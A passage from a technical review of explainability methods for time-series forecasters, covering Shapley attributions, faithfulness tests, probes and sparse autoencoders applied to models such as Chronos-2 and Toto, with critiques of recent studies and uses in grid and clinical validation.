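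TempShap measures how much each input reduced or increased the forecast's error, so an operator can't use it on tomorrow's forecast, before the actual outcome is known. A validator can use it afterwards to find out which inputs made the forecast less accurate.

### What replaces a hidden input

For models that can't accept gaps, the replacement value can completely change the explanation of the same forecast. Suppose a model forecasts load by averaging yesterday's load (60 GW) and the load a week ago (50 GW), which gives 55 GW. If the program replaces yesterday's load with a long-run average of 50 GW, yesterday's contribution is +5 GW. If it uses zero, the contribution is +30 GW. If it copies 64 GW from a colder day, the contribution is −2 GW.

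Zeros also make the input look like a total blackout. A neural network may never have trained on such a series, and its response to one reveals little about how it handles ordinary days. Marking values as missing, as the Karlsruhe method does, avoids choosing a replacement. But a history without its last week is also unusual, and the model may not respond to it normally.

More realistic replacements can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model uses temperature but not sunlight. If the program replaces the temperature with its overall average, sunlight correctly receives no credit. If the program instead infers a likely temperature from the other inputs, it fills in a warm day whenever the sun is strong, so sunlight appears to affect the forecast. A validator who wants to know whether a sepsis model uses doctors' orders should therefore avoid replacements inferred from the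 other inputs.

*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) measures how much this choice matters. It tests classifiers, not forecasters, on synthetic movement data for which the correct Shapley values can be calculated under either approach. Error is one minus the correlation between a method's scores and the correct values. On one dataset, filling with averages had an error of 0.00 against the correct values for that approach and 0.25 against those for inferred replacements. An explanation can therefore look inaccurate only because it is scored against the correct values for a different approach.

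Replacing hidden stretches of data with inferred values was nearly useless for comparing periods of time when the data was repetitive. In a regular walking pattern, each stretch can be inferred from the others, so their correct scores are almost equal and their ranking means little. Methods that inferred the hidden stretches had errors of 0.61 to 0.87 on one such dataset. When Papillon and colleagues divided the data by body joint instead of by time, one method's error fell from 0.87 to 0.22. Electricity demand also repeats, so scores for temperature or holidays are likely to be more informative than scores for individual weeks.

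### Testing whether attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does. The usual check is a deletion test, which hides inputs one after another, from the highest score to the lowest. If the attribution is faithful, the model's output should change faster than when inputs are hidden in random order. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the highest-scoring inputs first.

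*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), an early study, tested attribution methods on synthetic series in which the researchers knew which values mattered. Across several kinds of network, the methods generally failed to find those values reliably, mainly because they did not separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a variable. Scoring the time steps first and then the variables within each step improved the results substantially.

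Research on images had already raised similar doubts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods' heat maps can stay much the same when a model's parameters change. When Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of images and retrained the models, several methods did little better than random rankings.

In the more recent *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) trained a neural network forecaster on 174,685 series of grocery sales and ran the deletion and insertion tests on 30 of them. Attribution order beat random order on average, and this result held across different random samples of background data. But the benefit varied widely between series. If the benefit follows a normal distribution, attribution order was no better than random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test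 and 27% in the insertion test. Someone relying on the explanation of one forecast can't tell from the average whether that explanation is better than random order.

The tests also seem to concern a different method from the one Kechyn proposes. His method reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes. The tests rank individual input values and depend on the background samples of a separate, gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. He emphasises that his method's contributions add up exactly to the forecast, but that is weak evidence of faithfulness. In the example with 100 and 140 GW, the method credits temperature with 20 GW if it is revealed first and 30 GW if it is revealed second, and the total is correct both times.

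Tests of faithfulness also have to replace hidden inputs, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared their method, also called GRAIL, with 12 alternatives on classifiers of synthetic signals, heartbeats and industrial sensor readings. GRAIL generates realistic replacements for hidden stretches, while WindowSHAP, one of the alternatives, uses a fixed value. The score below is the rank correlation between each part's attribution and the change in the model's output when the test removes that part.

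| Data and replacement used in the test | GRAIL | WindowSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals, realistic replacement | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| Synthetic signals, simple replacement | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Heartbeats, realistic replacement | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Heartbeats, simple replacement | 0.37 | 0.51 |

In all four comparisons, the method whose own replacement resembles the one in the test scores better. Menadjiev and colleagues recognise this problem and report both versions. They claim in their summary that GRAIL still wins on real data with the simple replacement, but in their results at least one alternative beats it on all four real datasets.

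Even when the replacement methods stay the same, two standard tests can disagree about which is best. Papillon and colleagues explained a classifier that detects heart attacks from electrocardiograms by scoring stretches of time. One test checked how well the scores of hidden stretches matched the resulting drop in the model's output, and the method that did best filled the gaps by copying from other recordings. The other test measured the average drop as the program removed stretches in order of their scores. A neural network that generated the missing values did best on that test, with 0.59 against 0.18 for copying. A hospital choosing an explanation tool could therefore pick either method, depending on which test it ran.

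These scores also depend on whether the explanation ranks time points or frequencies. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) tested a model that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequencies ranked most important changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. This is consistent with the model relying more on rhythm than on particular moments. But the two deletions aren't equally severe, because removing a frequency affects the whole recording, while removing a few time points leaves most of each heartbeat intact.

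A utility can run a simpler check on its own model by changing an input that an explanation marks as having no effect, while holding the other inputs fixed. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes that the forecast should then stay the same. This check can reveal an influence that the explanation missed, but it can't confirm the size of the scores that the explanation did assign.

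### Changing the process behind a series

Attributions explain one forecast at a time, but someone choosing a model wants to know how it will behave on a whole class of series. Jander and colleagues argue that changing individual observations in a time series isn't very meaningful, and that researchers should instead change properties such as trend or persistence. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 by generating 50 series with different random noise for each setting, then checking whether the forecasts showed the property they had set.

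| Property changed | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of a random walk (−0.05 to 0.05 per step) | Close to the history | Closer to zero |
| Persistence from one step to the next | Nearly flat forecast | Nearly flat forecast |
| Length of a regular wave (5 to 100 steps) | Preserved | Preserved |
| Steps between switches from rising to falling (5 to 100) | Fails from 50 | Fails from 25 |
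| Level at which a build-up drops to zero (5 to 100) | Mostly preserved | Smoothed from 25, lost from 50 |
| Long-range persistence of trends | Too smooth | Too smooth |

They recommend Chronos-2 for series with drift or regular switches, rate the two models equally on waves, and advise against both where persistence matters. However, a good forecast doesn't always reproduce the properties of the past data, and a nearly flat forecast can be right for a series with little persistence.

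The study's advice on drift has a similar weakness. The random steps had a standard deviation of 1, so the average of 200 steps had a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than any drift the study tested. Most of the drift visible in any one history was therefore due to chance. A forecaster given a list of the six drifts used in the experiment would minimise squared error by carrying forward only about a sixth of the drift in the history. TimesFM-2.5's pull towards zero, which the study treats as a bias, may have produced better forecasts than Chronos-2's closer match.

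The objection doesn't apply to regular switches and build-ups, where the future follows almost entirely from a fixed rule. Those results are a good reason to prefer Chronos-2 for something like a storage tank that fills steadily and empties at a set level. But Jander and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the models failed on switches because the stretches were long or because the history contained so few of them. Chronos-2 accepts far more than the 200 steps they gave it, so a user should repeat the test with as much history as the model will have in practice.

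### Catching a wrong forecast

Chronos-2's load forecast for TransnetBW was too low on 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas holidays. Hertel and colleagues' explanation shows that the load on 6 January, a public holiday, had lowered the forecast. An operator who saw this in advance might have raised it.

But in the explanation for 2 May, which also followed a holiday, the previous day's load again lowered the forecast and the holiday marker again raised it, and Hertel and colleagues don't list that day among the model's difficult ones. To recognise that the January forecast was too low, an operator would have to know how much demand normally returns after the holidays, and could compare that with the forecast without the explanation.

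Only tests with people can show whether explanations help them catch errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps didn't reliably help clinicians notice a biased model's errors. But that model classified X-rays and the explanations were pictures, so the result may not apply to a list of scores beside a load forecast. Hertel and colleagues, Kechyn, and Papillon and colleagues evaluated their explanations on models and data, not on users. Menadjiev and colleagues name a user study as their next step.

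Such an experiment should count the good forecasts that people spoil as well as the bad ones they correct. Suppose operators review 100 forecasts, ten of them badly wrong. Without explanations, they correct four of the ten and spoil five of the other 90. With explanations, they correct seven and spoil 15. The share of errors caught rises from 40% to 70%, but the operators correct only three more bad forecasts and spoil ten more good ones. The explanations help overall only if the benefit of correcting a bad forecast is more than 3.3 times the harm of spoiling a good one.

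The comparison group also matters, because operators who see Shapley values might do better than operators who see only the forecast just because the scores remind them that yesterday was a holiday. Giving the second group a plain note about the holiday, along with the model's errors after earlier holidays, would show whether the Shapley values themselves help.

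## Experiments on what forecasters represent internally

Changing a forecaster's inputs shows how its forecasts respond, but not how the network produces them. With a public model such as Chronos-2, researchers can also record the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and forecast, and alter those numbers while the model runs. If the numbers show what the network has detected in a series, they might help a validator judge how the model will behave in conditions that past data don't cover.

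### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple model that predicts a known property of a series from the network's internal numbers. Suppose researchers generate 1,000 series with different slopes and give each one to a forecaster. At one layer, they record the vector *h* that the network computes, and on 800 of the series they fit a linear regression:

slope ≈ *w* · *h* + *b*.

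The forecaster's own parameters stay fixed. If the regression predicts the slopes of the other 200 series accurately, that layer contains the slope in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

A forecaster may not use information that a probe can recover from its internal values. For example, a network's last layer might hold two numbers, the latest value and the slope over the past day, and its forecast might be 1 times the latest value plus 0 times the slope. A probe would recover the slope perfectly, but the forecast would be flat however steeply the series was rising.

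Probes also find only the properties that researchers thought to test. Sparse autoencoders find recurring patterns without a list of properties to test. They are designed for networks that represent more patterns than they have numbers to store them in, which researchers call superposition. A network with two numbers, for example, can represent three patterns as arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. As long as only one pattern occurs at a time, the arrow's direction identifies it, but neither number corresponds to a single pattern.

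The autoencoder is a separate small network trained on the forecaster's recorded vectors. Its encoder turns a vector *x* of perhaps 1,000 numbers into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature:

*f* = max(0, *Ax* + *a*),  *x̂* = *Df* + *d*.

Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ|*f*(*i*)|,

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt vector and the second is a penalty on active features. Suppose λ is 0.01. Rebuilding a vector from three features whose activations sum to 6, with a squared error of 0.02, costs 0.08. Rebuilding it perfectly from 40 features whose activations sum to 30 costs 0.30, so training favours the three. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest features. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the series that activate it most.

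In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's internal numbers, let the rest of the network run as usual and compare the new forecast with the original. They can set a feature to zero, copy in the internal state from another series, or add a vector calculated to have a particular effect. If the forecast changes, the altered numbers can influence it. But the change may put the network in a state that no real series would produce, so this doesn't prove that the network relies on those numbers in ordinary use.

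### What probes can recover

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, probed the foundation models Chronos and MOMENT on synthetic series. The series had seven kinds of structure: persistence from one step to the next, level shifts, random walks, mixtures of waves, waves with distorted timing, trends, and shifts in variance.

Probes recovered persistence, trends and level shifts with low error. Recovery of most properties barely improved after the second layer, but shifts in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Mixtures of waves and distorted timing were the hardest to recover. All seven properties were easier to recover from Chronos than from MOMENT. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because the network may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

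Early recovery of a trend is weak evidence that a network has computed it, because the slope of a series is a weighted sum of its values, which a linear probe can calculate without any network. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on the raw series recovered trends nearly perfectly. For the speed at which a series returns to its average, probes on the raw series did no better than chance, while probes on the networks' internal numbers did very well, so the networks' processing had made this property, unlike the trend, linearly recoverable.

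The results for combined structures are harder to interpret. Pandey and colleagues say in their abstract that probes do worse on series that combine two structures, which suggests that the structures interfere with each other. Their main results report a different test. They added the internal vectors for two separate structures and compared the sum with the vector for a series containing both. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in most layers, which they take as a sign that the model combines structures almost by simple addition. Mixtures of waves combined with level shifts were an exception.

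A cosine similarity near 1 is weak evidence unless unrelated vectors score much lower. If all of a model's vectors share a large common part, any two will have a high cosine similarity. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second numbers, but their cosine similarity is 0.98.

In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) used real data and stricter comparisons. They studied Toto on BOOM, the benchmark of computer-monitoring data, and tried to recover four properties of each series. For comparison, they trained models directly on the raw data and probed a copy of Toto with random parameters. Each score below is an average over five ways of dividing the data. It combines the share of each class that a model identified with the share of its answers that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

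| Property | Probe on Toto | Best model on raw data | Probe on untrained Toto | Probe trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval (short or medium) | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Part of the computer system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

The first column shows that all four properties can be recovered from Toto to some degree, but the other columns show that only the sampling interval and the type of measurement are easier to recover from Toto than from its input. Even these two differences may be partly due to limited training, because the models on raw data learned from only 500 series at a time, whereas Toto had already trained on a large collection.

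Probes can also fail when the data change. Mavani and colleagues trained one on BOOM to estimate how far parallel series shift in the same direction at once, then tested it, without retraining, on other data that included European electricity load and prices. The probe did worse on that data than always guessing the average. A new probe trained on those series might have worked, so Toto may still represent the property there. But someone monitoring a model with the old probe wouldn't know that the probe's readings had become useless.

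### Removing features from Chronos-T5

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the largest version of the original Chronos (710 million parameters). Each autoencoder had 8,192 features and kept the 64 largest activations for each vector. Mishra labelled a feature if its activity on synthetic series correlated with a known property, such as seasonality or a level shift, and only 17.2% of the features met this criterion.

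He then removed features from three encoder layers and measured the CRPS, for which lower is better, on data from electricity transformers.

| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Rise in CRPS, median feature | Rise in CRPS, most harmful removal | CRPS as 64 features are removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
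| Final | 59.8% | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

All 392 single removals made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested. His results for the final layer cast doubt on this. In a larger run on that layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by almost the same amount, about 2.37, but removing all 200 together barely changed it, from 3.59 to 3.58.

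These results are consistent with each other if most of the 2.37 comes from the autoencoder itself. To remove a feature, the program replaces the layer's vectors with the autoencoder's imperfect copies, which may harm the forecast even if the feature does nothing. The different starting scores also suggest this, since an untouched model would score the same whichever layer was being studied. Comparing the forecast after each removal with the forecast from the autoencoder's complete copy would isolate the feature's effect.

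Copying errors can't explain the results for the middle layer, where removing one feature did about 30 times as much damage as the median removal. A few features there seem to matter a great deal. Mishra suggests that the layer detects sudden changes, because 1,024 of its features were labelled "upward level shift". But fewer than ten were labelled as detecting downward shifts, which would be odd for a general detector of change and may be a quirk of the labelling. The analysis also connects labels and damage only by layer, so it doesn't show that the most important features were the ones labelled as detecting shifts.

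Deleting parts of the model at the final layer lowered CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73 in a run with 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each, but a larger run with 1,024 stretches and eight forecasts for each found no improvement. Mishra attributes the improvement in the smaller run to removing features that help on other kinds of data but get in the way on this dataset.

### Autoencoders designed for time series

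A standard autoencoder treats every vector separately, so its features can switch on and off between neighbouring patches of nearly identical data. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) penalises this switching, but less strongly where the data really change. It also has some features shared by all variables and others reserved for one variable, such as oil temperature.

In tests on PatchTST with three sets of electricity-transformer data, forecasts made from TSAE's rebuilt vectors were 4% to 26% closer to the original forecasts than those from the next-best of four other autoencoders. This lead may come partly from an extra round of training, not given to the others, in which TSAE learned to preserve the forecasts.

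Better copying did not make the features more meaningful. Liu and Xie measured how closely features followed simple properties of the data, such as slope or volatility, and TSAE ranked fourth of five methods on two of the three datasets. About 200 to 250 of TSAE's 2,048 features were active for each patch, too many for an operator to read as an explanation of one forecast.

Individual features can still be useful to study. When Liu and Xie deleted shared features that tracked a property of the data, the forecasts changed 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as when they deleted features that were active about as often but tracked that property less closely. For features reserved for one variable, the ratio was 3.0 on one dataset but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two.

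Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, took a different approach that needs no access to the forecaster's internals. Their autoencoder breaks down the input series, rebuilds it from a few features and checks that the forecaster's output stays nearly the same. The main terms of its training loss are

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + η · (number of active features) + ‖F(*x*) − F(*x̂*)‖²,

where F is the forecaster. Two further terms encourage the features to support "what if" changes and new combinations. This could help a bank or utility whose vendor sells forecasts without releasing the model, but the features describe patterns in the data that affect the forecast, not the steps by which the model computes it.

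Oublal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations hold up on different data by training on one set of transformer data and testing on another. A score for how much the forecast depended on the chosen features fell only from 2.12 to 2.09. A score for finding the right time steps fell from 0.741 to 0.641, a larger drop than for any of the three rival methods, although TimeSAE still ranked first. The paper reports the same scores of 2.12 and 0.741 for an unrelated synthetic dataset, which may be a copying error.

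The most detailed attempt to produce features that professionals can use comes from intensive care. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict events such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than a week, rather than future values. Each feature in their autoencoder combines a few clinical variables with up to four time windows, so it might represent low blood pressure with rising lactate during a patient's second day. A language model then labelled each feature based on the patients whose data activated it most.

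Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of these labels, and their average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The labels are plausible partly because training rewarded features that drew on variables from a single organ system. Without the time windows and this grouping, the share of features that fit one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, yet the explanations reflected the network's predictions about as well. A feature can therefore look coherent to a doctor because of a constraint that has little to do with how the network works.

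The autoencoder's explanations reflected the predictions better than older methods did on four of the five network types tested. On one of those four, removing the measurements that the autoencoder ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.063 for the best alternative. On the fifth type, the change was 0.016, compared with 0.071 for the best alternative, because that network mixes information about different variables in a way the autoencoder can't separate.

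Yeo and colleagues also had a language model turn the features into written explanations. Judges generally preferred the clinical reasoning in these explanations to that in explanations based on ordinary attributions, but the two kinds were nearly tied on faithfulness. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the features' labels, which means that much of it came from the labels' wording.

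### Information that doesn't reach the forecast

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether forecasters use the information that probes can read. They generated pairs of 256-step histories that had the same random noise but differed in one property, then compared how the two 16-step forecasts differed. For example, if one history rises by 1 MW an hour and the other by 2 MW, the forecasts should move apart by 1 MW an hour, which counts as a response of 1. If they move apart by only 0.46 MW an hour, the response is 0.46. The response is negative if the steeper history gets the less steep forecast.

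The study covered nine foundation models and seven properties, for a total of 63 combinations. In most combinations, probes did almost as well as the best possible estimate, with a median score of 0.98 out of 1. The median response was 0.46. The table shows seven of the models and two of the properties.

| Model | Trend: probe | Trend: response | Wave frequency: probe | Wave frequency: response |
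|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

A probe can recover the trend from Timer-XL almost perfectly, yet the model's forecasts rise less steeply when the history rises more steeply. TimesFM-3's forecasts respond to trends almost exactly as they should, although a linear probe can barely find the trend inside the model and a nonlinear probe didn't recover it well either. A validator who relied on probes would wrongly approve Timer-XL for series with trends and wrongly reject TimesFM-3.

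A response below 1 isn't always an error. Yang and colleagues compare each model with a reference forecaster that is given the type of series. Without that information, a rise could be a lasting trend or part of a slow wave, so a forecast between the two is reasonable. This could explain a response of 0.6, but a response of −0.8 is much harder to justify when the series really follows a straight line.

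They then tested whether the networks could produce the right response. For each input, they calculated a small change to the internal state that should produce it, made that change and let the rest of the network run. The median response was 1.00, so the later layers could produce the correct forecast in all the cases where the network normally didn't. Altering the input changed the internal state in an almost entirely different direction from the calculated change, with a median cosine similarity of 0.03.

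This locates the problem but doesn't explain it. The researchers calculated the internal changes from the forecast they wanted, so success shows that the later layers are easy to steer, not that they contain unused information about trends. The researchers also shuffled the targets, so that each input's change aimed at a different input's forecast. The changes were just as simple in 51 of the 63 combinations. Sixteen shared directions were typically enough with or without shuffling. A 16-step forecast can vary in only 16 independent ways, so the number of directions may reflect the forecast's length more than anything the models learned.

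When the input was altered, 99.6% of the resulting internal change had no direct effect on the forecast. This share would be high even for a random change in a large network, because the forecast has only 16 numbers and nearly all directions in the internal state have no direct effect on them. For an internal state of 1,000 numbers, it would be about 98.4%.

Mavani and colleagues found a similar gap in Toto by mixing internal states between series. They took series that were about to be calm and blended in the state from either a series about to spike or a randomly chosen series. The pre-spike state usually raised the probe's estimate of future spikes more than the random state did, as intended. But on average, it produced spikier forecasts than the random state in fewer than half the cases.

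However, the probe performed poorly, explaining only about 11% of the variation in future spikes, no more than a probe on six simple statistics of the input. If Toto holds little information about coming spikes, transferring its internal state can't be expected to transfer the spikes. Mavani and colleagues also note that Wiliński and others had steered forecasts by adding trends or regular cycles to a network's internal state, so their result is specific to this property and this kind of exchange.

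### Untrained networks, small networks and synthetic series

Yıldırım cites an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders can extract seemingly meaningful features even from transformers with random parameters. Untrained networks still pass on information about their inputs, and an autoencoder can find patterns in that information. A feature that activates when a series jumps may therefore reflect only the jump in the data, not anything the network learned.

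Yıldırım addresses this concern by judging features by their effect on forecasts instead of their apparent meaning. That helps, but features of an untrained network can affect its output too. A stronger check is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy, as Mavani and colleagues did with probes. The untrained Toto scored above the shuffled-label level on all four properties, which justifies the concern, but the trained model scored higher still. Mishra did not make this comparison for Chronos, so it is unclear how many of his labelled features depend on training.

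Small forecasters may have nothing for an autoencoder to untangle. Yıldırım trained autoencoders on his one-layer version of PatchTST, with between half and four times as many features as the layer had dimensions. If the layer had packed many patterns into few dimensions, the larger autoencoders should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smaller ones, but forecast error differed by only 0.2% on average. Multiplying the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by an average of 0.03 standard deviations of the data.

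He concludes that forecasters don't need superposition to do well on the usual benchmarks, and that the benchmarks may be too simple to require it. This is reasonable for one-layer networks, each trained on one dataset, but we can infer little from it about a foundation model that has to handle thousands of kinds of series. The large effects of a few features in the middle of Chronos-T5 suggest that such models are organised differently. For a utility with its own small network, though, a sparse autoencoder may add little to simpler tests.

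Most of these experiments also rely on synthetic series, because nobody knows the true trend of real data such as electricity demand and researchers therefore can't check whether a probe has recovered it. Yang and colleagues compromised by adding artificial trends and waves to real data. Across the nine models, probes still recovered the additions well, with a median correlation of 0.94, but the forecasts' response to an added trend depended heavily on the data it was added to. For the strongest trends, the response was 0.89 on electricity consumption, 0.71 on weather and −0.62 on transformer data.

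The negative figure may not be a mistake. The test assumes that the added trend continues, but if rises in transformer data usually reverse within a day, it would be sensible to forecast a reversal here too. A response measured on clean synthetic series also can't show how the same model will respond to a trend in a utility's own data.

### What a validator could do with such findings

A validator would benefit most from a warning that a model will fail under conditions nobody has tested. None of these eight studies reports, among its main results, a case where internal measurements predicted a failure before it happened. The closest result comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared nine models. The models from which a probe could best recover wave frequency also tended to respond to it most strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For the strength of seasonal persistence, the correlation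 was 0.82.

Even there, the probe has little practical value, because anyone who can generate the test series can also measure the model's response by comparing its forecasts, without access to its internals. Comparing forecasts revealed the reversed trends in Timer-XL, which the probes did not detect.

A small experiment could be convincing. Researchers could train 20 networks that differ only in their random starting values and score equally well on ordinary days. Because of underspecification, these networks may still behave differently in a storm. The researchers would use only internal measurements to name the five networks most likely to fail, before testing all 20 on storm data. If five networks failed, random guessing would identify at least four of them about once in 200 attempts. The internal measurements would also have to do better than a check that lowers the input temperature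 and compares the forecasts.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a more modest goal. An autoencoder trained on a forecaster's internal states during ordinary operation should reconstruct those states accurately, so a large reconstruction error could warn operators that the model is in an unusual state. The eight studies don't report testing such an alarm. An alarm set to go off in 1% of ordinary hours would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

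The alarm would be unnecessary on a record cold morning, because the temperature itself shows that the input is unusual. It could help when every input is within its normal range but the combination is new, such as a mild holiday with very low wind. But the probe that Mavani and colleagues moved to new data failed without warning, so an alarm that depends on internal states needs testing on the kinds of change it is supposed to detect.

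Correcting a model by changing its internal state is also not yet practical. Yang and colleagues trained a simple readout to predict, from that state alone, the change that would produce the right response. The median response was 0.58, compared with 0.23 for a fixed change applied to every input, but the shape of the forecast was still far from correct. Training the readout also required synthetic series for which the researchers knew the right answer. Before applying anything similar to a real series, an operator would need to know which property the model was mishandling, and by how much.

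For now, these methods seem most useful for finding possible problems that a validator can then test in other ways. One feature that Yeo and colleagues linked to a high risk of death represents shock treated with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A network that relies on this feature may be learning partly from doctors' decisions, as the first Epic sepsis model did with antibiotic orders. Finding the feature isn't enough to show whether that is a problem, because patients on these drugs are also very ill. But a validator can use it to choose which inputs to remove, then measure how much accuracy falls to see how much the network depends on them.

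This would work at another hospital only if the dictionary of features remained valid there. Yeo and colleagues applied a dictionary built on an older database, MIMIC-III, to newer patients in MIMIC-IV. Its faithfulness score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, while that of a standard attribution method fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The network was as accurate on the new patients as on the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.861. The test therefore shows that the features can remain valid when the data change but the network stays accurate. It doesn't show whether they remain valid when the network starts to fail, which is when a validator would need them most.
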